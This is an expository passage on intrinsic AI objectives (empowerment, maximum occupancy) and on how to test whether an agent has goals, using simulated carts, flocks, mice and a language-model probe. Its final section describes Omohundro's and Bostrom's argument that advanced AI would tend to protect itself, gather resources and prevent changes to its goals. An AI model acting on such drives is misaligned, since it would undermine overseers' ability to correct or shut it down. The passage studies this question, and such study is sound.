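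A search for variety can produce such an orderly flock because the count covers only future views, so the present view can be monotonous. In a close group flying the same way, small changes of speed or direction quickly rearrange what each agent sees, whereas a scattered agent would see much the same view whatever it did.

More agents drifted away from the flock when they looked fewer than four steps ahead. The number of sensors also matters, because almost every view is unique if agents have too many, and they see too little detail if they have too few. Agents that started far apart or facing different ways broke up into smaller groups, because they could not reach a flock within the four steps they searched.

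Charlesworth and Turner tested whether the assumption that others fly straight produces the alignment by itself. They tried other forecasts, in which an agent expects its neighbours to keep a certain degree of order, then fed the resulting order back into the forecast and ran the simulation again. The forecast order and the actual order converged on the same high value, although in one version the flock broke up if the forecast order was below about 0.9.

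They also trained a neural network on ten million of the agents' decisions. Agents controlled by the network flew much as before, although it used only each agent's speed and its current and previous views, and did not search possible futures. An observer therefore could not conclude from the flocking that the agents were weighing up their options.

*Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (Turner, 2023) replaced the count with the entropy of future views, so rare and common views no longer count equally. Fast agents with moderate turning rates again formed aligned flocks. With other speeds and turning rates, the same objective led to disordered swarms or rotating clusters, which Turner compares to insects and fish.

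Turner then added random turns to the paths the agents expected others to take. Small amounts of this noise made the flock more orderly, and the best amount cut its remaining disorder by about half. His explanation is that real neighbours wobble, so a forecast that includes some wobble is more accurate. The flock lost its order only when the expected turns reached about 45 degrees per step, whereas random errors in the agents' actual steering destroyed it at about 12 degrees.

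### Tethered pendulums and a divided flock

Not every objective of this kind produces aligned flocks. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the fast method of Tiomkin and colleagues to several agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that disturbs its own control. The program applies water-filling to each agent in turn, given what the others are doing, until no agent can gain by changing.

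In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with its own motor. Each agent sought control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually rose and stayed up, and the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could rise together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Shah and colleagues counted a pendulum as up if it was within about 57 degrees of vertical, a generous standard.

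They then made one agent maximise the empowerment of the other. The second pendulum now rose in many cases where its own motor was too weak to lift it. They had programmed the helper to pursue the other agent's empowerment, so its help did not emerge from self-interest.

The second experiment used 125 agents that flew at constant speed and had a built-in tendency to line up with their neighbours. With only this tendency, they soon all flew the same way. When each agent also steered to increase its empowerment, meaning its control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and its overall alignment stayed close to zero. Agents in a uniform flock have little control over their heading, so steering for empowerment kept them from forming one. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 steered to increase the empowerment of the remaining agent, the leader. They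 lined up with each other, and the leader flew the opposite way.

Charlesworth and Turner's agents sought varied views and formed one flock, while these agents sought control over their headings and formed two. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what the agents sense. The physics also differs, because only the agents seeking control had a built-in tendency to align with their neighbours' direction. Nobody has run both objectives with the same senses and physics, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference.

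### Which results recur?

Keeping to the middle of an enclosed space is the most widely shared result. It appeared with the causal entropic force, empowerment and controllable information production, in settings from a small grid to the ant's arena. The same three objectives also raised poles. This agreement is less surprising for at least the last two, because Tiomkin's fast version of empowerment and controllable information production both measure how far small changes now shift later states. An unstable position will score well on either. The agent following the maximum occupancy principle, which uses no such measure, kept the pole swinging.

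Agents also learned to avoid death under both empowerment and maximum occupancy, provided that death left them with nothing to do. Moving towards objects such as a stone, a block or a ball has also appeared with more than one method, but only where the program counts what happens to the object or what the agent could do with it. Other results have so far appeared with only one method each. In Shah and Tiomkin's comparison, only controllable information production got the hanging humanoid upright, and crafting on the scale seen in *Crafter* has appeared only with the skill-based estimate. Whether a group lines up depends on the details of the model.

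None of these agents had a physical body, and some of the methods would be hard to use on a real robot. The ant trained for 500 million steps, which would take about 19 months at ten actions a second. In *Crafter*, the program copied the state of the game and tried several skills from the same moment, which is impossible with a real robot. Shah and Tiomkin's planner needs exact equations for how a machine responds to small changes, and they plan to replace these with learned models. For flocks, the comparison with nature uses only a few summary figures, such as the degree of alignment. Shah and colleagues propose fitting their models to recordings of real flocks and swarms, to test whether the models explain the motion better than a simple rule that each animal lines up with its neighbours.

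## How much of the apparent goal comes from the designer's choices?

The simulated mouse lured the cat away from the food without being programmed to, but its designers had decided which moves it could make, how far ahead it looked, how randomly the cat moved and what counted as death. Designers also decide which variables a program counts, such as the inventory in *Crafter*. These decisions may select the outcome just as a score would. If so, a designer who adopts a general objective still specifies a goal through the rest of the model, where readers are less likely to look.

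A designer could even build in a goal on purpose. Jung and colleagues thought that empowerment would fail if the task were to hold a pole at a slant. A designer could get around this by adding a few buttons that can be pressed only while the pole leans at 20 degrees. For an occupancy agent, the buttons wouldn't have to do anything, because its objective rewards variety in the presses themselves. The objective still wouldn't mention an angle, but the agent would have a reason to hold the pole at 20 degrees.

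Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compare theories of behaviour partly by whether goal-directed action emerges "without being explicitly encoded". The word "explicitly" leaves open how much a designer can encode in other ways.

### The two doors again

The two-door example is small enough to test one design choice at a time. In the original version, the safe room has two actions, the dead state has one, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the occupancy agent's chance of picking the safe door after various changes to the model.

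| Change to the model | Chance of picking the safe door |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| The dead state has two labelled actions, neither of which does anything | 50% |
| The dead state has three such actions | 2.5% |
| The program measures entropy relative to a uniform policy | 50% |
| The variety of states also counts, and the agent's remains shift at random among four states | 0.2% |
| Actions in the room are pushes of any strength, over an interval of width 2 | 99.8% |
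| The same pushes in larger units, so that the interval has width 0.5 | 0.2% |

If the room offers n actions and the dead state m, the odds in favour of the safe door are

(n/m)^(γ/(1 − γ)).

The exponent is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for a factor of 0.99. The horizon therefore sets the strength of the preference, but the direction of that preference depends only on which place has the longer list of actions.

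Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that programs for computing empowerment usually have the same list of actions in every state, and a move into a wall just leaves the agent where it is. Giving a dead agent useless actions extends this convention, so it is less arbitrary than it may seem. The convention doesn't affect empowerment, because actions that do nothing add nothing to it. But an occupancy agent values the actions themselves, so its preference for life disappears if a programmer gives it the same actions in the dead state.

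Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reran the four-room test with nine actions in every living state, while keeping a single action for the dead state. This changed the agent's behaviour, because it now had as many actions to choose from in a food corner as in the middle of a room.

An empowerment agent at the two doors always chooses the room if its sensors can distinguish the results of its two actions. If they can't, both places have zero empowerment and the agent has no preference.

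The last two rows of the table differ only in units. A push spread evenly over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative if w is less than 1. With a width of 0.5, every step in the room scores −ln 2, so the dead state, which still scores zero, becomes the better option. The proof that no state is worth less than death assumes a finite number of actions, so it doesn't rule this out.

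### Comparing the agent with a default policy

Researchers often measure how far a policy π departs from a default policy π₀, instead of measuring its entropy alone. The agent's score for a step is then

−D(π‖π₀) = −Σ π(a | s) ln [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)].

D is the relative entropy of the two policies. It is zero if they give every action the same probability and positive otherwise. If the default policy is uniform, the score equals the original entropy, H(A | s), minus ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s.

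It removes every preference the agent had. No step can score more than zero, and an agent that follows the default policy scores zero at every step. Any departure from the default in a state the agent might visit makes the total negative. If nothing else counts towards the score, the default is therefore the best policy in every world and for every horizon. If the default is uniform, the agent walks at random. It has no reason to avoid an absorbing state, because taking the only action available there also scores zero. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran such an agent in the four rooms, it died very quickly.

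Rearranging the formula splits the occupancy agent's original score into two parts:

H(A | s) = ln |A(s)| − D(π‖uniform).

The second part on its own produces only a random walk. The agent's preference for some states over others must therefore come from the first part, which rewards it for having more actions available. If every living state has nine actions and the dead state has one, the agent receives ln 9 for each step it stays alive and nothing after that. This is a survival reward, and it even counts as extrinsic under the definition Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use, because the number of available actions depends on neither the policy nor the probabilities of moving between states.

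Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider a default policy that chooses evenly among the same nine actions in every state, including the dead state. Each step scores H(A | s) − ln 9. Subtracting the same constant from every step doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent behaves as it did under the original objective. The researchers find it hard to justify a default that includes actions the agent cannot take, but this equivalent version has an explicit penalty of ln 9 for each step in the dead state.

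### A noisy room and a noisy button

The designer also chooses the weight β, which sets how much the variety of states counts. To test its effect, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that whatever the agent did there, it was equally likely to stay put or land in any neighbouring cell. One meal filled the agent's energy store, but in the noisy room it could not steer towards the food. The agent spent more time in this room as β rose and less as the discount factor rose. The same objective could therefore make the agent seek out noise or avoid it, depending on two numbers the designer set.

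In another test, pushes on the cart sometimes failed in the right half of the track. With β at 0, the agent avoided that half more as failures became more common. With β at 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate, because a push that always works or always fails adds no variety. Some settings shortened the agent's life considerably.

In one half of the four-legged robot's arena, noise randomly shifted each of the robot's 27 measured quantities up or down by a small percentage. A shift of 1% added as much entropy as a shift of 7%, because each produced two equally likely results. At 1%, robots with a positive β preferred the noisy half. At 5% and 7%, robots with a small β avoided it, because the noise could make them fall.

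An agent may also choose noise over information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent with two buttons. The "read" button leads to one of two states, depending on a hidden fact about the world. The "noise" button leads to one of two other states at random, regardless of the hidden fact. After pressing either button, the agent stays in the resulting state forever, with only one action available.

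With equal weight on actions and states, the occupancy agent presses the noise button with probability 2/3 and reads with probability 1/3. The noise button has two possible results, while reading has only one because the hidden fact is fixed in any given world. The agent makes these three results equally likely.

Suppose someone infers the hidden fact from the agent's history and tosses a coin if the agent pressed the noise button. They will be wrong one time in three, but never if the agent always reads. The agent's horizon makes no difference, because all the variety comes from the first step.

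The result does depend on β. When β is 0, the agent presses each button half the time. When β is −1, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention as a rough approximation to empowerment, it reads two-thirds of the time.

The example is a fair criticism of maximum occupancy as a theory of exploration. It is weaker evidence that such an agent would ignore useful information, because the agent in the example cannot act on what it reads. If the hidden fact were the location of food, reading could help the agent stay alive, so it would have a higher value.

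### Kiefer's hidden constraint

Kiefer argues more generally that agents driven by empowerment or active inference seek variety under an explicit constraint that the designer supplies. Under empowerment, varied observations count only to the extent that the agent's actions determine them. Active inference adds the agent's built-in preferences.

Maximum occupancy appears to have no constraint, but Kiefer finds an implicit one in how the model divides the system into actions and states.

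His main example is death, and he thinks a dead state without any variety is plausible only in toy models. A real body decays when it dies, and its matter can then be arranged in many more ways. An agent that wanted to maximise the entropy of the whole system should therefore favour death. The two-door table includes a simple case. If the agent's remains shift among four equally likely states, they produce two bits of variety per step, while the living agent's actions produce only one, so the preference for the safe door reverses.

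Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues can reply that most of their agents had β at 0, so a decaying body would have added nothing to the score. But this reply depends on somebody having decided that a moving leg is an action of the agent and a decaying leg isn't. Kiefer calls this prior distinction between agent and environment a "sense of self", and in these simulations the designer provides it. His argument therefore identifies an assumption that kept the published agents from seeking death, but doesn't predict that they should have sought it.

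### When minimising free energy means staying alive

The objective of active inference can also turn out to be a familiar reward. In the version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues analyse, the agent minimises the expected value of

ln [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′)],

added up over future steps with a discount factor. Here p is the probability of the next state given the action, and q is the agent's built-in preference for that state.

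In a deterministic world, each action has only one possible result, so p is 1 and the cost of a step is −ln q(s′). Minimising this cost is the same as maximising a reward of ln q(s′). If the agent prefers all living states equally and death much less, it receives one fixed reward for each step alive and a lower one for each step dead. For example, if a hundred living states have a preference of about 0.01 each and death has 0.0001, each step alive is worth ln 100, or about 4.6, more than each step dead.

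Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best. The designer can therefore replace the two rewards with 1 for life and 0 for death. This makes the agent that minimises free energy the same as the survival agent that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used for comparison. In their cart test, the two agents behaved more alike the further ahead the free-energy agent looked.

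The proof works only if the world is deterministic, the future is endless and discounted, and the agent prefers all living states equally. If actions have uncertain results, p no longer drops out, and the agent also gains from unpredictable transitions. Kiefer adds that fuller versions of active inference also maximise the entropy of the agent's choice of policy. Such an agent would vary its behaviour more than a pure survival agent.

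### Is a general objective a reward in disguise?

With empowerment, most of the apparent goal comes from the designer's choices. Once the designer has fixed the world's dynamics, the sensors and the horizon, each state has a set empowerment value, whatever the agent then does. A programmer could compute these values, store them in a table and give them to a standard learning algorithm as ordinary rewards.

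Viteri and colleagues use empowerment as a reward in this way. Their example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. If the agent plays instead, the display stays on and the agent can change the digit shown. The agent receives an average of half a bit of empowerment per step if it plays and none if it inspects, so an agent that maximises this reward never inspects.

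A stored table is still different from the objective. If the floor in the middle of a room becomes slippery, an agent that recomputes its empowerment will avoid the middle, while one that relies on the old table will keep going there.

The path entropy behind the causal entropic force can also go into a table, because its imagined futures don't depend on the agent's policy.

The path entropy in maximum occupancy differs from a fixed reward because it depends on the policy. An action taken with probability p earns −ln p. Pressing a button therefore earns 0.69 if the agent presses it half the time but only 0.11 if it presses it nine times out of ten, so no fixed reward can represent that press. A fixed reward also can't make random behaviour strictly better than every predictable alternative, because in a fully known world at least one best policy always takes the same action in the same state.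 In a room with two equally safe buttons, an occupancy agent does best only if it presses both equally often, whereas an agent with fixed rewards can be indifferent between them.

Maximum occupancy as a whole is therefore not equivalent to an ordinary reward. But when only actions count, it includes an ordinary reward of ln |A(s)|, where |A(s)| is the number of actions available in state s. This reward produces the preference for staying alive, and the rest of the objective makes the agent vary its behaviour.

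### One objective in several worlds

Defenders of general objectives can reply that a designer has to choose a body and a world for any agent, including one with a conventional reward. A designer who writes a score for keeping a pole upright also has to choose the motors, the track and the time step. A general objective at least removes the need to write a new score for each task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used the same weights in their main tests with the four rooms, the mouse, the cart and the quadruped, and changed only the discount factor, which ranged from 0.98 to 0.999. The agents behaved differently in each world, in ways that suited it.

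This shows that the objective is general, but a survival reward is nearly as general. That reward, with a tiny bonus for food in the four rooms, also kept agents alive in all these worlds, though their behaviour was less varied.

A designer can also determine an outcome without foreseeing it. The mouse's list of moves doesn't include running around an obstacle, and few people could have predicted that behaviour from the formula. But once Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had chosen the world, the actions, the weights and the discount factor, they had also fixed the best policy, because their equations have only one solution.

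How much this matters depends on whether the designer was describing a fact or making a decision. An animal with no energy left cannot act, so a model that gives it no choices at that point reflects a fact about animals. In contrast, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose 36 degrees as the angle at which a balancing pole fails, to give it more room than the usual 12 degrees. With the usual limit, the wide swings that they compare to dancing would have ended in failure. Nothing in the physics makes 36 degrees a point of no return, since the cart simulated by Wissner-Gross and Freer could lift a pole that hung straight down.

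The objection is therefore right that an occupancy agent's preference for staying alive does not come from the objective alone, because the designer creates that preference by giving the dead state fewer choices. The objection is much weaker as an account of how the agent stays alive. Nobody had to work out the route to the food or the trick with the cat, and the agent would need different methods in a different world.

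## How can one test whether the agent has a goal?

A simple test is to push the pole and see whether the cart brings it back upright. A cart that balances the pole to keep its options open would pass, and so would a cart rewarded for keeping the pole upright. Passing shows that the behaviour is goal-like, but not that the upright pole is a goal of the agent. Whether it is depends partly on what it means to have a goal. Some accounts are based on how a system corrects its errors, others on what best predicts its behaviour, and others on what it represents internally.

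### Correcting errors

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A gun can serve a purpose, but nothing in its workings directs the shot at a target. In a target-seeking torpedo, signals from the target steer the machine. This is *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the machine's output and keeps it from overshooting.

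A machine can have a goal and still fail to reach it. If it overcorrects, it swings more and more widely and misses its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. So a cart that drops its pole may still have had the goal of balancing it.

On this account, both carts have an upright pole as their goal, because both respond to a lean by reducing it. The method can't distinguish them because, by design, it considers only how a machine's outputs relate to its inputs, not its internal structure. Keeping options open is harder to count as a goal, because it isn't a definite relation to any object or event. The option-seeking cart therefore has a goal that nobody specified, an upright pole, but not its designer's objective of keeping options open. The occupancy agent lets its pole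 swing and corrects it only near the limit, so its goal is at most to stay within that limit.

### Predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways to predict what a system will do. One can apply the laws of physics to its parts, which he calls the *physical stance*, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the *intentional stance*. In his view, a system has goals if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict its behaviour.

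*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Someone who explains a falling stone by a desire to reach the ground still has to explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. The network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning can be stated in a few words.

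Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They describe an *agent* by a goal and a policy that takes the best action for that goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description and updates them with Bayes' rule:

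P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. In the test, a triangle moved around a maze with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. The devices could react only to their last move and the cell in front of them. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. A hundred random moves gave a 92% probability of a device, although neither the agent nor the device descriptions predicted the moves well.

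For the cart, the result depends on which goals the observer considers. If these are only pole angles, the test may classify the option-seeking cart as an agent whose goal is an upright pole. It may also classify the cart as a device, since "push the cart towards the side the pole leans" is a short rule too. Adding "keep options open" to the possible goals doesn't help the observer tell the two goals apart while the environment stays the same, because both predict much the same motion.

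### Looking inside

On a stricter account, an agent has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents the outcome and guides the agent towards it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests, includes a scale for purpose whose lowest level is purely reactive behaviour with no goal representation.

One can check whether an empowerment program has a particular goal by reading its code. The program picks the push that leads to the highest empowerment. The upright pole is among the states it simulates, but nothing marks it as a target. In a program that penalizes leaving the vertical, the penalty formula contains the target angle. By this test, only the second program has an upright pole as its goal. The first does represent its general objective, because it calculates empowerment and acts on the result.

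Reading a goal from a trained neural network is much harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They described a grid to the model in text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They also recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and trained a small network called a *probe* to reconstruct the grid from these activations.

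The probe identified about 70% of the cells correctly and usually placed the goal within two cells of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid the probe reconstructed. Many of the model's mistakes were therefore sensible given an inaccurate map, but a test of behaviour alone could have counted them as evidence against a goal.

It is less certain that these representations guide the model's moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. A probe can find information in places where changing it doesn't affect behaviour.

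### Changing what the actions do

Another approach is to change the environment and see whether the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

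The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it should choose left.

This doesn't show whether the mouse has the cheese or a particular square as its terminal goal. To find out, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. For example, an experimenter could hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse goes. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way from the one it chose. A mouse that cares only about cheese has no reason to change its choice, but one that cares about being on the right-hand square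 now has to choose left.

Under their formal definition, an outcome is terminal for a decision if two conditions hold. First, the agent's policy must still respond to changes in how the outcome comes about after the experimenter has removed all the outcome's further effects. Second, that response must disappear if the agent's decision no longer affects anything.

### A rod, a clamp and two lamps

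The same logic applies to the rod from the section on empowerment, which an agent can tap left, tap right or leave alone at each step. Suppose the agent can plan far enough ahead to lift a hanging rod with several hundred well-timed taps. An agent that seeks positions with high empowerment would raise the rod and keep it up, and so would an agent rewarded when the rod is upright.

The experimenter now adds a clamp and two lamps. The clamp grips the rod permanently as soon as it is upright. The lamps work only while the rod hangs down, when a left tap lights the red lamp, a right tap lights the green one, and doing nothing leaves both dark. The table gives the agent's one-step empowerment in bits, assuming the agent can see the lamps.

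| | Rod upright | Rod hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | 1.58 | 0 |
| With the clamp and lamps | 0 | 1.58 |

Three actions can give at most 1.58 bits in one step, so no position in the new world can give more than a hanging rod does. The option-seeking agent should let the rod hang. The agent with the reward should still lift it, because it gets no reward from the lamps and the clamp will hold the rod in the right place. The upright rod was therefore at most an instrumental goal for the option-seeking agent.

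A version closer to the formal definition removes the clamp and lets the lamps work at every angle, so that all positions offer equal empowerment. The experimenter then reverses the controls, so that a command to tap left taps right. The agent with the reward must reverse its commands to keep the rod upright, but the option-seeking agent has no reason to change its own.

These predictions assume that the agent knows about the change. If it follows a fixed policy learned in the original world, it may keep lifting the rod, whatever its training rewarded. The neural network that Charlesworth and Turner trained to copy their flocking agents would have this problem, because it doesn't search possible futures. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a trained policy that can no longer learn generally doesn't count as an agent. They count the whole training process as the agent, because it would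 produce a different policy in a different world. An experimenter could retrain the policy with the clamp and lamps in place, but that would also test the training process.

Some real experiments make similar changes. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their occupancy agent a larger energy store, for example, it ignored food most of the time. Arghal and colleagues placed a locked door between their language model and the goal square, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

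The key was mainly an instrumental goal, since the model usually left it alone once it was no longer useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model was still sometimes drawn to a useless key because its training text links keys with progress in games. The experiment cannot show whether this attraction is a weak goal in its own right or just a habit.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. They start with a *utility function* U, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For every average utility that the agent could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actual behaviour and compare it with a prediction of uniformly random choice:

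score = max average of Σ [ln π_U(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

Here π_U is the predicting policy, n is the number of actions and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. A mouse that chooses between left and right at random scores zero. One that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores ln 2, or 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent failure also counts as evidence of a goal.

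Uniformly random behaviour scores zero for every utility function. An occupancy agent with plenty of energy in open space chooses almost at random, so its score will be close to zero for any goal. As it runs out of energy, most actions become dangerous, its choices narrow, and its score for eating rises.

The small example from the section on maximum occupancy, where an agent can walk left, walk right or eat, shows how large this change can be. If we treat each energy level as a separate one-step decision and eating as the candidate goal, we get the following scores.

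| Energy left | Chance of eating | Score for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Three units | 39.6% | 0.01 |
| Two units | 53.5% | 0.09 |
| One unit | 99.95% | 1.09 |

The highest score with three actions is ln 3, or 1.10. The evidence that eating is a goal therefore goes from almost none to nearly the strongest possible, although the agent's objective never changes. With plenty of energy, the agent may follow that objective perfectly and still score close to zero, because the objective rewards randomness in the agent's own choices, which a utility function over outcomes cannot express. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score means only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, so the agent may still be goal-directed.

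The score also does not reliably separate instrumental goals from terminal ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its behaviour looks at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one, provided that any utility function is allowed for each. Once the world's dynamics are fixed, the positions and speeds of the cart and pole determine their empowerment. Some goal about those positions and speeds will therefore predict an empowerment agent's behaviour at least as well as any goal about empowerment. The clamp and lamps separate the two kinds of goal by changing which positions have high empowerment. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that only fit behaviour in one setting, but leave this to future work.

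### What each account concludes about the cart

The accounts disagree about a cart that balances its pole only to keep its options open.

| Account | Is the upright pole a goal? | Is keeping options open a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Yes, because the cart corrects the lean | No, because it isn't a definite final condition |
| Intentional stance | Yes, while it predicts the motion well | Yes, and it still predicts well if the world changes |
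| Internal representation | No, because nothing marks it as a target | Yes, because the program calculates and compares it |
| Causal adaptation | Only as an instrumental goal | Yes, as a terminal goal, if the model includes it as an outcome |

Only the feedback account rules out the general objective as a goal, and it doesn't distinguish instrumental from terminal goals. The causal account draws that distinction most clearly, but the modeller must first add the number of options to the model as if it were an ordinary outcome. This is possible for empowerment, which has a fixed value in each state, but much harder for maximum occupancy, whose reward depends on the agent's own policy.

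### Thermostats, rocks and degrees

Under several of these accounts, even very simple machines have goals. A thermostat corrects errors in the temperature, so it is purposeful under the feedback account. According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett considers it the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. A rule, "if it is too cold, start heating", describes it about as briefly as a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". Under the stricter causal account, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat and its designers together may be an agent.

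*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that gives every outcome zero fits all possible behaviour, because no other action would have scored higher.

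One reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so finding a little of it in a thermostat is harmless. MacDermott and colleagues' score partly supports this reply. A rock can do only one thing, so its score is at most ln 1, which is zero. A thermostat that only switches a heater on or off can score at most ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision, while a machine with many actions can score much more.

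But the total also grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that makes the only right choice every minute for a day would score nearly 1,000, far more than a mouse that makes one choice. The score measures how much evidence there is that behaviour serves a goal, not how sophisticated the system is. The score also depends on which outcomes the observer includes. If a system's own actions count as outcomes, the broken thermostat gets the highest possible score, as does any system that always acts the same way in the same situation.

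Another difficulty is that an agent's score depends on how precisely the goal is described. MacDermott and colleagues compared agents in a simulated grid with a cliff, each following the best policy for its reward. An agent with a single target square scored 37.8 for its own reward, while one with a target three squares wide scored 16.8, because more policies do well with a wider target. Similarly, the same cart would score differently for "keep the pole within one degree of vertical" and "don't let the pole fall".

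Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no general way to settle such questions. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by offering the mouse a different food, but each experiment can distinguish only between goals that someone has thought of. The experiment with the clamp and lamps can test whether an agent seeks an upright rod or high empowerment, but it cannot rule out that the agent simply seeks to light lamps.

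Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. For example, the trained policy that goes on lifting the rod doesn't adapt to the clamp and lamps on its own, but a system that includes the training process does.

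Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined a frame mathematically. The argument also doesn't imply that every frame is equally useful. Someone predicting what a cart will do tomorrow can leave out the training process if nobody is going to retrain the cart, but someone deciding what to reward has to include it. The choice of frame affects whether one calls the cart an agent, but not whether the cart lifts the rod once the clamp and lamps are in place.

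## Why does keeping options open resemble the pursuit of many different goals?

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program scored each position by adding up several features and learned from experience how much weight to give each one. It improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature that counted the program's available moves and subtracted its opponent's. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and people playing against it often had only one or two legal moves.

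A feature that made no difference to winning would have ended up with a weight of zero, so the Othello program kept its options open only because this helped it win. Hibbard compares the program with the cart in *Causal Entropic Forces*, which raises its pole for the sake of future choices. Keeping options open was the cart's general objective rather than a means to a specified goal.

### Common means to different ends

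Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, improve themselves and prevent changes to their goals. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue certain things because these would make them more likely to achieve their goals, across a wide range of goals and situations. He listed survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

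A machine that calculates digits of π and one that makes paperclips both have to keep running, and both could benefit from more electricity. Staying on and having electricity are useful to both because they keep many outcomes possible, including more digits of π and more paperclips.

Hibbard accepts this pattern but thinks "drive" and "goal" are the wrong words for it, and prefers the term "unintended instrumental actions". In his framework, an agent chooses every action to maximise a single utility function, so it protects itself only when doing so raises its expected utility.

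### One end state or three

A small example shows how often keeping options open is the best way to pursue a randomly chosen goal. An agent at a fork can go left to an end state, where it stays forever, or right to a junction, where it can choose any of three other end states. Each end state has its own reward, and the agent is so patient that only the reward where it ends up matters.

Suppose we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal in three-quarters of cases. An agent that seeks empowerment also goes right, because the junction offers log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of control, and the left end state offers none.

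A less patient agent has a weaker preference for going right. Suppose the rewards, including the junction's, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Going right is then better in ½ + γ/4 of cases, where γ is the discount factor, which gives 72.5% for a factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0, the share falls to half, because the agent looks only one step ahead and there is one state on each side.

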